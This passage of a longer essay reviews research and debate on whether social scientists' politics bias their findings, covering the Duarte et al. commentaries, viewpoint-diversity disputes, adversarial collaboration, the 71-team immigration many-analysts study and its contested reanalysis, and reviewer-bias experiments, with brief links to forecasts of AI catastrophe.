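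Lee Ross says the serious charge would be that journals reject sound work because it challenges liberal beliefs, and he found no evidence of this in the article. Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams describe an experiment that could settle the matter, in which reviewers would rate a study of whether economic disadvantage explains a gap in test scores between racial groups. Some would read a version in which disadvantage explains most of the gap, and others would read an otherwise identical version in which it explains little. If liberal and conservative reviewers each rated the version that fit their views as more rigorous, politics would be affecting their judgment.

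Duarte and colleagues reply to Eagly that counterexamples don't refute them, because they never claimed that bias appears every time. They suggest that small biases could still add up, with a 1 percent disadvantage at each step of a career growing into a gap of 20, 40 or 80 percent. At a compound rate of 1 percent, those gaps would take about 18, 34 and 59 steps.

Duarte and colleagues also sketch how a false but popular idea could come to dominate the published record. Suppose researchers run 100 studies of an effect that does not exist. About 5 should produce a positive result by chance, but flexible analysis could raise that to 30. If researchers are three times as likely to submit a positive result as a null one, and journals are three times as likely to accept it, then a positive study is nine times as likely to be published. The ratio of positive to null studies in print would be 270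 to 70, so 79 percent of published studies would support the false idea. These figures use low or middle values from the ranges the paper gives.

They acknowledge that the calculation contains no evidence that biases accumulate and leaves out anything that might counteract them, such as professional norms. But they point out that a leading journal had just published the same kind of argument about small racial biases without that caveat, and they say anyone who accepts one argument should accept the other. This is a fair test of consistency, but a critic can be consistent by rejecting both arguments, which leaves the size of the damage unknown. The arithmetic about publication would also work for any fashionable idea, since politics affects it only by increasing the number of people who want the idea to be true.

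### Whether opposed biases correct each other

In their original article, Duarte and colleagues wrote that different people's biases could cancel each other out. Hans-Rüdiger Pfister and Gisela Böhm call this misguided. Political diversity, they argue, reflects conflicts of interest, and a compromise between interests has no special tendency to be true. For example, nobody expects an evolutionary biologist and an advocate of intelligent design to find a better theory by compromising.

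Peter Ditto and colleagues expect that adding conservatives would broaden the questions psychologists ask but would not bring the field closer to agreement. They analyzed more than 30 studies and found liberals and conservatives about equally prone to judge evidence by its political implications. Other research suggests that knowledge can make this bias worse. So they predict a divided literature in which each side defends its own methods and disparages the other's. They also fear an "equivalency bias", a tendency to conclude that both sides are equally flawed whether or not they are. Jennifer Cole Wright adds that disagreement within a community can make its members more tolerant, but disagreement between two close-knit communities often makes them less tolerant.

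In their reply, Duarte and colleagues say they regret writing "cancel out" and want enough non-liberals to keep other people's motivated reasoning in check. This changes the argument. If half of a group overestimates a quantity by 10 and the other half underestimates it by 10, the average is right even though nobody has noticed a mistake. Few research questions are like that. Criticism works by exposing a particular error, as Crawford did when he replaced mandatory prayer with voluntary prayer. One critic may be enough to expose an error, but other people have to respond to the criticism, and Ditto and colleagues doubt that they will.

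In a study published in 2019, Feng Shi and colleagues analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's leaning from how much the person contributed to liberal and to conservative articles, and a survey of editors suggested that this matched their actual politics. Teams with a balance of committed liberals and conservatives produced better articles, as rated on Wikipedia's own quality scale, than politically uniform teams. The difference was clearest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and science. On the articles' discussion pages, polarised teams had longer and more constructive debates than teams of moderates, and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often.

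This is evidence against the prediction that opponents will only quarrel, but it is weaker evidence about research. Editors choose which articles to work on, so people who enjoy productive arguments may have joined the mixed teams, and the better articles may have attracted more varied editors. Wikipedia rates articles higher for thorough coverage and good sourcing, but an article can have both and still repeat an error from its sources. Most importantly, Wikipedia forbids original research, so its editors summarise what others have published, which is much more like writing a textbook or a literature review than designing an experiment. A mixed team might well have objected to calling every optimist about natural resources a denier, but the evidence from Wikipedia cannot show whether such a team would have devised a better questionnaire.

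Andrew Gelman and Neil Gross raise the related objection that findings about small groups may not apply to whole disciplines. They have seen no good evidence that politically diverse fields produce better research than uniform ones, and as far as they know nobody has studied the question systematically. Duarte and colleagues reply that social scientists routinely apply results from small experiments to large populations, and they doubt that critics would demand such proof before supporting gender diversity. The second point is again about consistency and doesn't show that politically diverse fields produce better research.

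### Whether colleagues should know each other's politics

Several of the proposed remedies require conservatives to identify themselves. But Jim Everett, one of the few graduate students who called themselves conservative in Inbar and Lammers's survey, says more than one professor advised him to hide his politics. Keeping quiet protects a conservative's career, but if all conservatives do it, nobody can find conservative reviewers or collaborators. Everett thinks liberals must make openness less risky, since they have the power to do it. Inbar and Lammers likewise argue in their commentary that tolerance would be the quickest remedy, because the field already includes more varied opinions, especially on economics, than people express.

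Political orientation is usually invisible, so a group can be politically diverse without its members knowing it. In *Hidden figures* (2021), the philosopher Uwe Peters concludes that in one common kind of scientific group, full knowledge of who holds which views is likely to make the group's thinking worse. A known conservative among liberals may face prejudice, and colleagues may discount a good objection because of who made it. Peters thinks a group can avoid these problems and still benefit if its members have only partial knowledge, for example that some colleagues are conservative but not which ones.

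Partial knowledge could help because people prepare more carefully when they expect opposition. In a 2013 experiment, Denise Lewin Loyd, Katherine Phillips and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans read a murder mystery, pick a suspect and prepare to argue with someone who had picked a different one. Participants prepared more thoroughly when that person was from the opposing party, although the mystery had nothing to do with politics.

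Peters's argument complicates the usual recommendations. Adding politics to a diversity statement fits his advice, because it tells everyone that dissenters may be present without identifying them, but a list of conservative reviewers does not. Keeping dissenters' politics private is also hard in a small laboratory, where people talk over lunch, and it is easier for some kinds of criticism than others. A dissenter can question a statistical test without revealing any politics, but someone who proposes to study prejudice against Christians may reveal theirs.

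### Which viewpoints are missing

Beate Seibt and colleagues, writing from Norway and Portugal, accept that social psychology lacks some viewpoints but deny that conservatism is the most important one. One of them attended Haidt's show of hands but could not raise a hand because none of the options fitted. They say that many Europeans see both American liberals and conservatives as right of centre, for instance in their doubts about the welfare state, and that a field representing the world's political opinions would need pacifists, communists, separatists and jihadists. They also think that social psychology's individualism, which suits conservatives better than the left, has probably done more harm than its liberal theories.

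Ross thinks the field mainly lacks a newer kind of conservative, shaped by evangelical Christianity and resentment of social change. He suggests that people with the fiscal views of an Eisenhower supporter may be welcome, but that if they also accept abortion and gay rights, they are unlikely to call themselves conservative today. He notes that Duarte and colleagues seem untroubled by the near-disappearance of academics far to the left of the Democrats. Kevin Binning and David Sears would give priority to ethnic and racial diversity, since social psychologists can already find political challenges in more conservative disciplines such as economics.

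In their reply, Duarte and colleagues concede a good deal. They say they want non-liberals of any kind, including centrists, libertarians and people with no interest in politics, though they still think that differences in viewpoint improve research more than demographic differences do. This is sensible, but it makes the ratio of liberals to conservatives a rough guide at best. The most useful critic is someone who doesn't share the assumption in question, and who that is depends on the subject. A group may need a member who trusts markets if it is convinced that AI companies will always cut corners, or one who has seen regulation work if it is convinced that regulation always fails.

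It is also doubtful that many conservatives would join the field. John Hibbing and colleagues argue that liberals and conservatives differ in basic dispositions, such as tolerance of uncertainty, and that most conservatives today do not want to be social scientists. Duarte and colleagues agree that self-selection matters, but reply that some of these differences have been hard to replicate and that a field whose research questions were less liberal might attract different people.

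Richard Nisbett accepts that conservatives face prejudice but criticises the best-known evidence for it. Inbar and Lammers asked psychologists how inclined they would be to favour the liberal over an equally qualified conservative when hiring. The lowest possible answer was "not at all", so nobody could report a preference for the conservative. Nisbett surveyed 16 prominent social psychologists, and 13 said they would welcome more conservatives in the field. Asked to choose between two equal candidates, seven picked the conservative, seven picked the liberal, and two had no preference. Sixteen people questioned by a well-known colleague cannot represent the profession, but his criticism of the original question is sound.

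### Better methods instead of new members

Many commentators accepted the diagnosis but wanted to change research practices rather than the political makeup of the field. Mark Brandt and Travis Proulx point out that the target article's examples are errors of interpretation. The prayer study ended without testing the necessary conditions, the ethics study used a broad name for a narrow measure, and the environmental study assumed its conclusion by using the word "denial". Researchers also make such errors on subjects with no political content, so a field could teach people to recognise them without asking about anyone's politics.

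Thomas Kessler and colleagues propose that researchers systematically vary their study materials. Psychologists have often reported that conservatives are more easily disgusted than liberals. In Kessler's studies, either group could appear more easily disgusted, depending on whether the examples included things that tend to disgust liberals, such as pollution. Anthony Washburn and colleagues offer a checklist in which researchers ask what they want to be true and why, state the theory behind a prediction as an if-then sentence, work out the best case for rival predictions, and invite someone who disagrees to review or join the project.

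Bas van der Vossen goes further and wants scholars who study politics to stay out of it, giving up party work and campaign donations much as medical researchers should avoid drug-company money. This would remove some of the incentive to defend a side. But scholars can stop donating without changing their beliefs, and outsiders would then find it harder to check their political leanings.

Evolutionary psychologists study sex differences and prejudice in ways that many liberals dislike, and critics have accused them of promoting a conservative agenda. Yet in a survey of 168 doctoral students at six American universities, only 2 of the 31 evolutionary psychologists were Republicans or libertarians, compared with 21 of the other 137. All 31 placed themselves on the liberal side of the scale. Joshua Tybur and Carlos David Navarrete conclude that a strong nonpolitical theory can lead researchers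 to hypotheses that their own politics would never have suggested. The sample is small, and some critics would dispute that evolutionary psychology is free of political assumptions. But the example does show that a politically uniform group can produce work that many on its own side dislike.

Duarte and colleagues welcome nearly all of these proposals and adopt Washburn's checklist. But they doubt that methods alone are enough, because people are bad at seeing their own biases and not all researchers will restrain themselves just because some can.

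"Breaking Groupthink", a 2020 commentary by Jay Van Bavel, Diego Reinero and colleagues, argues that scientific identity and norms hold ideology in check even when all the scientists in a group vote the same way. It appeared in the same journal issue as Honeycutt and Jussim's model of political bias. Van Bavel and colleagues accept that scientists have political loyalties, but they argue that people belong to several groups at once, and that which identity guides them depends on the situation and the group's norms. A psychologist at work is also a scientist, and scientists are supposed to value accuracy, doubt claims and look for faults in each other's work. "Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results", by Reinero and Van Bavel, concludes that psychology should focus far more on good research practices and rewards than on researchers' politics. Part of their case depends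 on how often politically slanted findings replicate.

The argument is plausible for errors that a sceptical colleague would recognise. A reviewer who wants to find fault will notice a small sample or a missing control group, whatever the paper's politics. The argument is less convincing for the shared assumptions that worried Longino. People can follow the norm of scepticism without knowing which of their own beliefs to doubt, and the environmental denial scale passed peer review under these norms.

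The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Jussim (2023), one of the original six authors, says scientists' political biases need not be a problem if any one of three conditions holds: the field contains plenty of people with different politics, the topic is apolitical, or the field's norms and practices guarantee that unjustified claims get weeded out. Van Bavel and Reinero believe the third condition largely holds, and Jussim doubts it. They disagree about how well researchers in particular fields catch mistakes, and the answer could easily differ between psychology and AI.

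### Political motives and the pursuit of truth

The dispute became more heated in April 2025, when the Trump administration sent Harvard University a letter of demands. One was that an outside body audit students, staff and leaders for "viewpoint diversity", so that every department would have it. The letter did not define the term. Lisa Siraganian, a professor of comparative thought and literature at Johns Hopkins University, begins with this letter in *Seven Theses Against Viewpoint Diversity*, an essay for the magazine of the American Association of University Professors.

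She traces the campaign for viewpoint diversity to conservative activists, above all David Horowitz and his "Academic Bill of Rights" of 2002. She describes Heterodox Academy, an association that Haidt co-founded to promote open inquiry, as a conservative organisation. She thinks its supporters argue in bad faith and that their real aim is to get more conservatives hired.

She also argues that viewpoint diversity is incoherent, because valuing variety for its own sake would mean admitting every discredited theory. Biologists would have to reconsider a triple helix for DNA, and chemists to teach that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. She says that nobody has shown that ideological diversity helps scholars find the truth, and that the experts in each programme are best placed to judge what counts as knowledge there.

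The sociologist Mark Horowitz (not the activist Horowitz) and Lee Jussim answered her in *Truth, Trust, and the Case for Viewpoint Diversity*. They concede that the administration's campaign echoes the 2002 document, but they say that the idea is much older and that the Supreme Court relied on it in 1978 when it let universities consider race in admissions for the sake of a "robust exchange of ideas". They cite a poll in which 17 percent of Heterodox Academy's members called themselves progressive and 14 percent conservative. They also say openly that they want more non-leftists in universities, so she can hardly accuse them of hiding that aim.

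Both sides have a point about motives, but motives matter less than either side suggests, because a person with bad motives can still make a true claim about how research goes wrong. Motives do matter for the remedy, because somebody has to carry it out. In 2015 Pfister and Böhm warned that selecting scholars by their politics invites political control, and Richard Shweder objected to making political beliefs a criterion for appointments. Duarte and colleagues called Pfister and Böhm's warning hyperbolic and said they had never asked for quotas. In 2025 the US government demanded an audit of viewpoint diversity in every department at Harvard, with new hiring wherever it was lacking. The warning no longer looks hyperbolic, though this doesn't discredit the original proposals, which were voluntary.

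Horowitz and Jussim have a good answer to the charge of incoherence. They want diverse viewpoints only on unsettled questions, and they call a question settled when the evidence is so strong that it would be perverse to doubt the answer. Whether phlogiston exists is settled in this sense. The critic at Public Discourse (2025), a conservative journal, adds that Siraganian calls viewpoint diversity incoherent without defining it. But people also disagree about what is settled, and their politics can influence that judgment. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is unsettled by any reasonable standard, so Siraganian's comparison with discredited theories does not apply to it.

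Their answer on truth is weaker. They cite surveys by Horowitz and colleagues in which scholars' opinions follow their politics:

| Claim | Share who accept it | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural factors overwhelmingly explain poverty among black people in inner cities | 72% of liberal sociologists | 37% of moderate sociologists |
| Biological differences may partly explain why fewer women work in science and technology | 7% of liberal sociologists | 25% of moderate sociologists |
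| Corporate interests actively suppress renewable energy | 81% of liberal economists | 27% of libertarian economists |

Since conflicting views cannot all be right, Horowitz and Jussim infer that somebody's claims are political distortions, but this does not follow. Evidence about poverty or markets can shape a person's politics, just as politics can shape how a person reads the evidence, and on a hard question some careful people will be wrong without being biased. The figures for economists also suggest that diversity may do little to produce agreement. Economics has more political variety than sociology, yet its liberals and libertarians still disagree sharply. Their disagreement does let an outsider see that the question is contested, which a uniform department might have hidden.

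### Opponents who agree on a test in advance

Both sides recommend adversarial collaboration, which brings opponents into the same study without changing who works in the field. In the version Duarte and colleagues take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, opponents first acknowledge each other's strongest points and list exactly where they differ. Before seeing any results, each says what evidence would move them towards the other's position, and they then agree on how to collect it.

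The third step matters most. A researcher who dislikes a result can nearly always find a flaw in the study, and may sincerely believe that the flaw explains the result. It is much harder for her to dismiss the result if she has already approved the design and named the result that would count against her. Horowitz and Jussim add that opponents have every reason to insist on a severe test, one that a false claim would probably fail. The method could also have exposed the problem with the environmental denial scale before anyone used it, because an opponent would have refused to accept its label.

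An early example of adversarial collaboration shows its limits. In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published a joint study of a famous error in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error came partly from the ambiguity of the word "and", and Kahneman disagreed. They agreed on experiments, with Mellers as arbiter. The results narrowed the dispute, but the two men still interpreted them differently, even though a few experiments could address the question and neither man had a political stake in the answer.

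Forecasts are harder, because the decisive evidence may not arrive for decades. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose team included Tetlock, tried the method on AI catastrophe. It brought together 11 people concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics, who exchanged arguments for eight weeks and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. At the end, the typical concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1 percent. Neither group had moved much, and even the most informative events would have closed only a small part of the gap.

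## Do researchers' politics change their findings?

Duarte and colleagues argued largely from examples, and so did their critics. Examples can prove that politics sometimes affects research, but they can't show how often, because each side picks its own. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect. Politics could affect how researchers choose questions, analyse data, or review each other's papers. Its effect on analysis is the hardest to study and has caused the fiercest argument.

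### What researchers choose to study

Eitan and colleagues (2018), in *Is research in social psychology politically biased?*, examined a large sample of abstracts from social psychology conferences. The abstracts described conservatives more negatively than liberals, and the research more often set out to explain conservatism than liberalism. The team also asked scientists to predict these results in advance. The scientists correctly predicted the direction of both differences but overestimated their size.

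The difference in tone does not prove bias, because an unflattering description may still be accurate. Stronger evidence of bias is that researchers more often ask why people become conservative than why they become liberal, with no obvious scientific reason to do so. Even if every study is sound, a field that does this will find many more causes of conservatism than of liberalism.

Economics allows a better test because economists' politics vary more. *Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2024) cites California voter registrations that showed 2.8 Democrats for every Republican in economics, compared with 6.5 in political science, 10.5 in anthropology and 44 in sociology.

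Jelveh and colleagues first identified the politics of some economists from their campaign donations between 1979 and 2012 and from 35 petitions. Of the 238 economists who had both donated and signed, 237 leaned the same way in each. The researchers then trained a program to predict these leanings from phrases in the economists' academic articles. They let the same phrase count as left-wing in one topic and right-wing in another, so that the program would not simply learn which topics each side prefers. The program predicted well for economists whose politics it had not been given, and they used it to estimate the leanings of those they had not identified from donations or petitions.

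If economists' politics left no trace in their technical writing, it should be very difficult to predict their politics from that writing. The results also showed that left- and right-leaning economists tend to work in different fields. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, since people study what they care about. But a discipline with a fair mix of opinions can then contain much more uniform specialities, and the specialists are the people most likely to check each other's work.

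### Economists' politics and their estimates

Jelveh and colleagues also gathered published estimates that matter for policy, such as the effect of minimum wages on jobs, the benefits of job training and the effect of unions on productivity. Economists tended to report estimates that matched the political lean of their language, with those on the left reporting estimates that supported government intervention and those on the right reporting ones that supported leaving markets alone.

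Their most striking example is the tax rate on top incomes. The best rate depends on how sharply people's reported income falls when tax rates rise, which economists express as an elasticity. Moving from the most left-wing authors' estimate of this elasticity to the most right-wing authors' estimate lowers the optimal top rate from 77 percent to 60 percent. A standard formula puts the revenue-maximizing rate at 1 / (1 + *ae*), where *e* is the elasticity and *a*, roughly 1.5 in the United States, describes how quickly incomes thin out at the top. On that formula, the two rates correspond to elasticities of about 0.2 and 0.44, so a modest disagreement about the elasticity can change the optimal tax rate substantially.

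This is a correlation, and Jelveh and colleagues say they lack the data and the design to establish a cause. Economists' findings could shape their politics, since one who finds that high taxes barely discourage work has a reason to support a party that favours high taxes. Economists also study different countries and periods, so part of the gap could come from their choice of subject. Testing whether politics affects the analysis itself would require researchers with different politics to answer the same question from the same data.

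### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke had already run such an experiment. In 2018 they invited social scientists to join a many-analysts study, in which many teams answer the same question from the same data. The question was whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The data came mainly from international surveys that asked whether governments should be responsible for things like health care, housing and jobs.

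All 71 teams, with 158 researchers between them, began by reproducing an earlier study that had found no effect, and then extended it as they thought best. They produced 1,253 statistical models, each estimating how support for social programs changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The middle 80 percent of the estimates ranged from −0.071 to 0.052, or from a fall in support of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 5.

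Before the teams analysed anything, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). About half chose 5 or 6, only 7.7 percent chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) later used these answers to sort the teams, classifying a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6. Because so few researchers wanted tougher laws, one member who had chosen 1 or 2 was generally enough to classify a team as anti-immigration.

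| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Statistically significant and in the lowest tenth of estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Statistically significant and in the highest tenth of estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The averages are in the order one would expect if politics affected the results, but they are close together. The anti-immigration teams stand out more for their extreme negative results, although these came from only 16 of their 134 models (11.9 percent).

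The 2022 paper on the experiment concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in their results. That analysis compared teams while holding many of their statistical choices constant. George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, suspected that politics influenced the results through these choices, so holding them constant would hide its effect. He joined Breznau to analyse the data again without holding the choices constant.

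After adjustment for each team's size, academic disciplines, statistical skill and experience of the topic, pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 higher than moderate teams', and anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 lower. The gap was 0.085, with a standard error (a typical margin of uncertainty) of 0.031. That is large enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

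Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of this gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine attitudes to different programs into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

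Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. This pattern is partly circular, because Borjas and Breznau scored each combination by the average result of the models that used it. With 58 combinations and only 71 teams, some scores must largely reflect the results of one or two teams.

Other participants rated the teams' designs without seeing the results, and gave moderate teams the highest ratings and pro-immigration teams the lowest. Borjas and Breznau think these participants may have noticed unusual choices that would produce outlying results. But they acknowledge that an unusual design can be closer to the truth than a conventional one.

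### How the gap depends on academic discipline

The raw averages differ by 0.033, but this difference counts every model equally, so a team that submitted 36 models has twelve times the influence of a team that submitted three. In *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) gave every team equal weight but made no other adjustments, and found a gap of about 0.05. Its standard error was about 0.03, so it could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for discipline alone raised the gap to 0.10 and made it statistically significant. The other adjustments made little difference.

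An adjustment can reveal a gap that the raw averages hide. Suppose political scientists use methods that produce higher estimates than sociologists' methods, whatever the researcher's politics. Suppose also that within each discipline, pro-immigration teams come out 0.10 above anti-immigration teams:

| | Anti-immigration average | Pro-immigration average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sociology | −0.10 | 0.00 |
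| Political science | 0.00 | 0.10 |

If 80 percent of the anti-immigration teams are in political science and 80 percent of the pro-immigration teams are in sociology, the overall averages are −0.02 and 0.02. The raw gap is only 0.04 because differences between the disciplines' methods offset most of the political difference. Borjas and Breznau defend their adjustment in roughly this way, arguing that disciplines teach different methods and may also differ in their politics.

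Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl found the adjustment much less convincing. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reproduces the published numbers but traces the result to "a coding error". *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a Stats and Society blog post that quotes the critique at length, explains that Borjas and Breznau had divided the teams into detailed disciplinary categories, some of which contained only one team. The adjustment compares teams within a category, so a team alone in its category cannot affect the political gap. This effectively excluded four teams with 80 estimates between them, and their results contradicted the claim of bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

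They raised two further objections. First, Borjas and Breznau had constructed the outcome and weighted the models differently from the 2022 paper, and using that paper's methods also made the effect indistinguishable from zero. Second, Borjas and Breznau had given no theoretical reason why discipline should hide a political gap. Auspurg and Brüderl warn that when an association appears only after an adjustment, the model is often wrong. Politics had no statistically significant effect in 81 of the 84 models they ran. The exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

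Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that their critics have offered no new evidence that calls for a correction. They have a point about the word "error", because dividing teams into fine categories is a choice rather than a mistake. A preprint of *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* described the four teams' data as "excluded". The later version has "effectively excluded", which is more accurate because the data were still in the calculation. But the four teams' results still had no influence on the gap.

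The original supplement also contains some evidence in Borjas and Breznau's favour. When they classified each team only by its lead author's discipline, the gap was 0.068 and still statistically significant. They also ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88 percent of them, though they used a looser threshold for significance than usual.

One pair of researchers found an effect in 88 percent of their models and the other found one in 4 percent of theirs, mainly because the pairs differed on which adjustments, outcomes and weights they thought reasonable to include. All the models use the same 71 teams, so running more of them does not add independent evidence. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) made a similar point in a separate dispute. When Auspurg argued for testing only "justified" models, they answered in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers disagree about which models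 are justified.

Both sides have also faced accusations based on their track records. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas find it suspicious that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, the commentator Noah Smith (2026) accuses Borjas of repeatedly using flawed methods that make immigration look bad. Neither record settles how to treat the four teams, because critics may choose studies that already look weak, and a researcher who has been wrong many times can still be right the next time.

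### What survives of the immigration experiment

Auspurg and Brüderl have the stronger argument about robustness. The finding is weak evidence because it depends on how one classifies a few teams' disciplines, and with only nine anti-immigration teams it was likely to be fragile. Borjas and Breznau themselves called their analysis exploratory and warned that the original experiment was not designed to test for political bias.

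But the reanalysis does not rule out that politics had an effect. With equal weight for each team and no adjustments, the gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.11. The experiment is too small to distinguish no bias from a bias larger than the one Borjas and Breznau reported.

Politics explained little of the disagreement between the research teams that Borjas and Breznau studied. Even in their preferred model, the teams' politics, disciplines, skills, experience and size together accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in the estimates. Most of the differences came from choices that had little to do with any of these. In an article for *City Journal*, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, Breznau and Borjas call the average political skew "small" but stress the extremes.

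It's also unclear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. Borjas and Breznau assume that immigration looks good if it increases support for welfare, because social scientists often treat such support as a sign of social cohesion. A commenter on the Stats and Society post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for social programs, so they would welcome a negative estimate.

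Borjas and Breznau's assumption is plausible for most of the participants. More than four-fifths were sociologists or political scientists, and scholars in those fields who favour immigration probably tend to favour the welfare state too, so they would prefer to find that immigration does not undermine it. But the analysis used only answers about immigration, so it cannot separate these researchers from the libertarians. Grouping them together would tend to hide a real bias, because the two groups' hopes would push the estimates in opposite directions.

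Before they saw the data, 55 percent of the researchers thought that immigration somewhat reduces support for social programs. This belief was almost uncorrelated with their views on immigration policy, so the two political groups did not start with different predictions. They could still have hoped for different results, but the organisers did not ask about that, so the researchers' expectations do not settle the question either.

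Despite these doubts, Heterodox Academy published a commentary calling the finding substantial evidence for the value of viewpoint diversity through adversarial collaboration, while noting that Borjas and Breznau had not drawn that conclusion. Even if the gap is real, the experiment could not support this claim, because it did not compare adversarial teams with ordinary ones.

### Whether reviewers favour welcome conclusions

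Peer review is easier to test, because an experimenter can change a paper's conclusion and keep everything else the same. In *Publish or Politic* (1975), Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists a short report comparing the well-being of student political activists, who had occupied a campus building, with that of other students. The report had two versions, which differed only in which group they reported to be psychologically healthier, and half the reviewers received each. The reviewers believed they were helping to test a new evaluation form.

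The more liberal reviewers judged the paper more publishable when its results reflected well on the activists. But this bias appeared in only some of the comparisons, and there was little sign of it when reviewers rated the paper on specific criteria of scientific quality. Accounts of the experiment often leave out the result for specific criteria, which is more useful because it suggests that politics influences a general verdict, where a reviewer can give weight to almost anything, more than a narrow judgment of whether a method is sound.

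*Ideological biases in research evaluations* (Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud, 2022) reports a similar experiment with Norwegian researchers, who rated invented studies of relations between majority and minority groups, including one on the effects of dialogue meetings. Research in this area draws on one theory that emphasises that contact between groups improves relations, and another that emphasises conflict between them. Finseraas and colleagues regard the assumptions of contact theory as closer to left-liberal views. They randomly varied whether a study's conclusion had left-liberal implications, but kept its design the same. According to Borjas and Breznau's summary, researchers who saw the left-liberal conclusion rated the design as better.

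This is stronger evidence of bias than anything in the immigration dispute. The experimenters randomly assigned the conclusion each reviewer saw, so the reviewers' skill, discipline and personality cannot explain the difference. It is also worrying that the conclusion affected ratings of the design, whereas the specific ratings in the 1975 experiment mostly stayed the same.

The bias need not be political, though. A reviewer who knows of many good studies that found benefits from contact has a legitimate reason to suspect the methods of a study that found none. Reviewers also favour their own theories on non-political subjects. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, found that reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical perspective. Political bias may be one form of this broader habit.

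### Whether slanted findings fail to replicate

If reviewers demand less of papers that suit their politics, more of those papers should fail when other researchers repeat the work. Reinero and colleagues tested this in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (2020). Their adversarial collaboration included Van Bavel, who doubts that politics does much damage, and Crawford, one of Duarte's co-authors.

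Researchers took 194 psychology articles whose findings others had already tried to replicate, with more than 1.3 million participants across the replications. Doctoral students in psychology, and later members of the American public, rated how liberal or conservative each article's abstract seemed. Both groups included people from across the political spectrum. Liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones, whatever the raters' own politics. There was modest evidence that findings with a stronger slant in either direction replicated less often. The statistical strength of the original result predicted replication much more consistently than slant did.

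This counts against the idea that psychology is full of liberal findings that fail to replicate. It supports Van Bavel and Reinero's view that good research practices matter more than researchers' politics. But replication projects cover psychology broadly, and much of the field has little political content, so the sample is not ideal for studying the politically charged topics that concern critics most.

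Replication also cannot detect a mislabeled measure such as the environmental denial scale, which would probably give the same correlation every time.

### What the studies miss when nearly everyone leans the same way

Most of these methods need researchers who disagree politically. Jelveh and colleagues chose economics partly because the other social sciences have too few Republicans for statistical methods to detect partisan differences reliably. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the same quantity. If 50 are on the left and 50 on the right, the standard error of the gap between the two groups' averages is 0.2 times the standard deviation of individual estimates. If 98 are on the left and 2 on the right, it is about 0.71 times the standard deviation, so a bias would have to be about three and a half times as large to be equally detectable. Adding a thousand more left-wing researchers would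 hardly help, because the right's average would still depend on two people.

When all researchers lean the same way politically, there are no results from the other side to compare with theirs. If the true value is 10 and a shared outlook adds 3 to each researcher's estimate, the estimates will cluster around 13, just as they would if the true value were 13 and nobody was biased. Collecting more estimates from these researchers would make the average more precise but no closer to 10.

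The immigration experiment illustrates how a group's makeup could affect its overall answer. If Borjas and Breznau's adjusted differences are real, then with 31 pro-immigration teams and only 9 anti-immigration ones, the average across all teams would be about 0.005 above the moderate teams' result. With equal numbers of each kind of team, it would be about 0.010 below. The change is small compared with the spread of the estimates, but averaging more teams from the same population would not remove it. The moderate teams' result may also be wrong.

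The experiment also gave every team the same hypothesis and the same survey questions, so it could not detect bias in either. Researchers in a field might never ask whether immigration affects some other outcome, or might word their surveys in a way that favours one answer. Experiments on reviewers miss these biases too, because reviewers can only judge papers that someone has written. In a set of slides on ideological bias, Finseraas warns that researchers in a uniform field can become falsely confident that they have clear answers, and that their debates may fail to correct the bias.

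Researchers can test reviewers by reversing a paper's conclusion even if everyone in the field has the same politics, because the test compares reactions to two versions of a paper rather than the reactions of two political groups. The same test could be used on people who study AI catastrophe. Reviewers would all read about the same experiment on an AI system, but some would read that the system was dangerous and others that it was safe. If the two groups rated the experiment's method differently, that would show that the conclusion had affected their judgment, but not whether the cause was politics, prior evidence or loyalty to a theory.

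## How each part of politics argues for and against AI catastrophe

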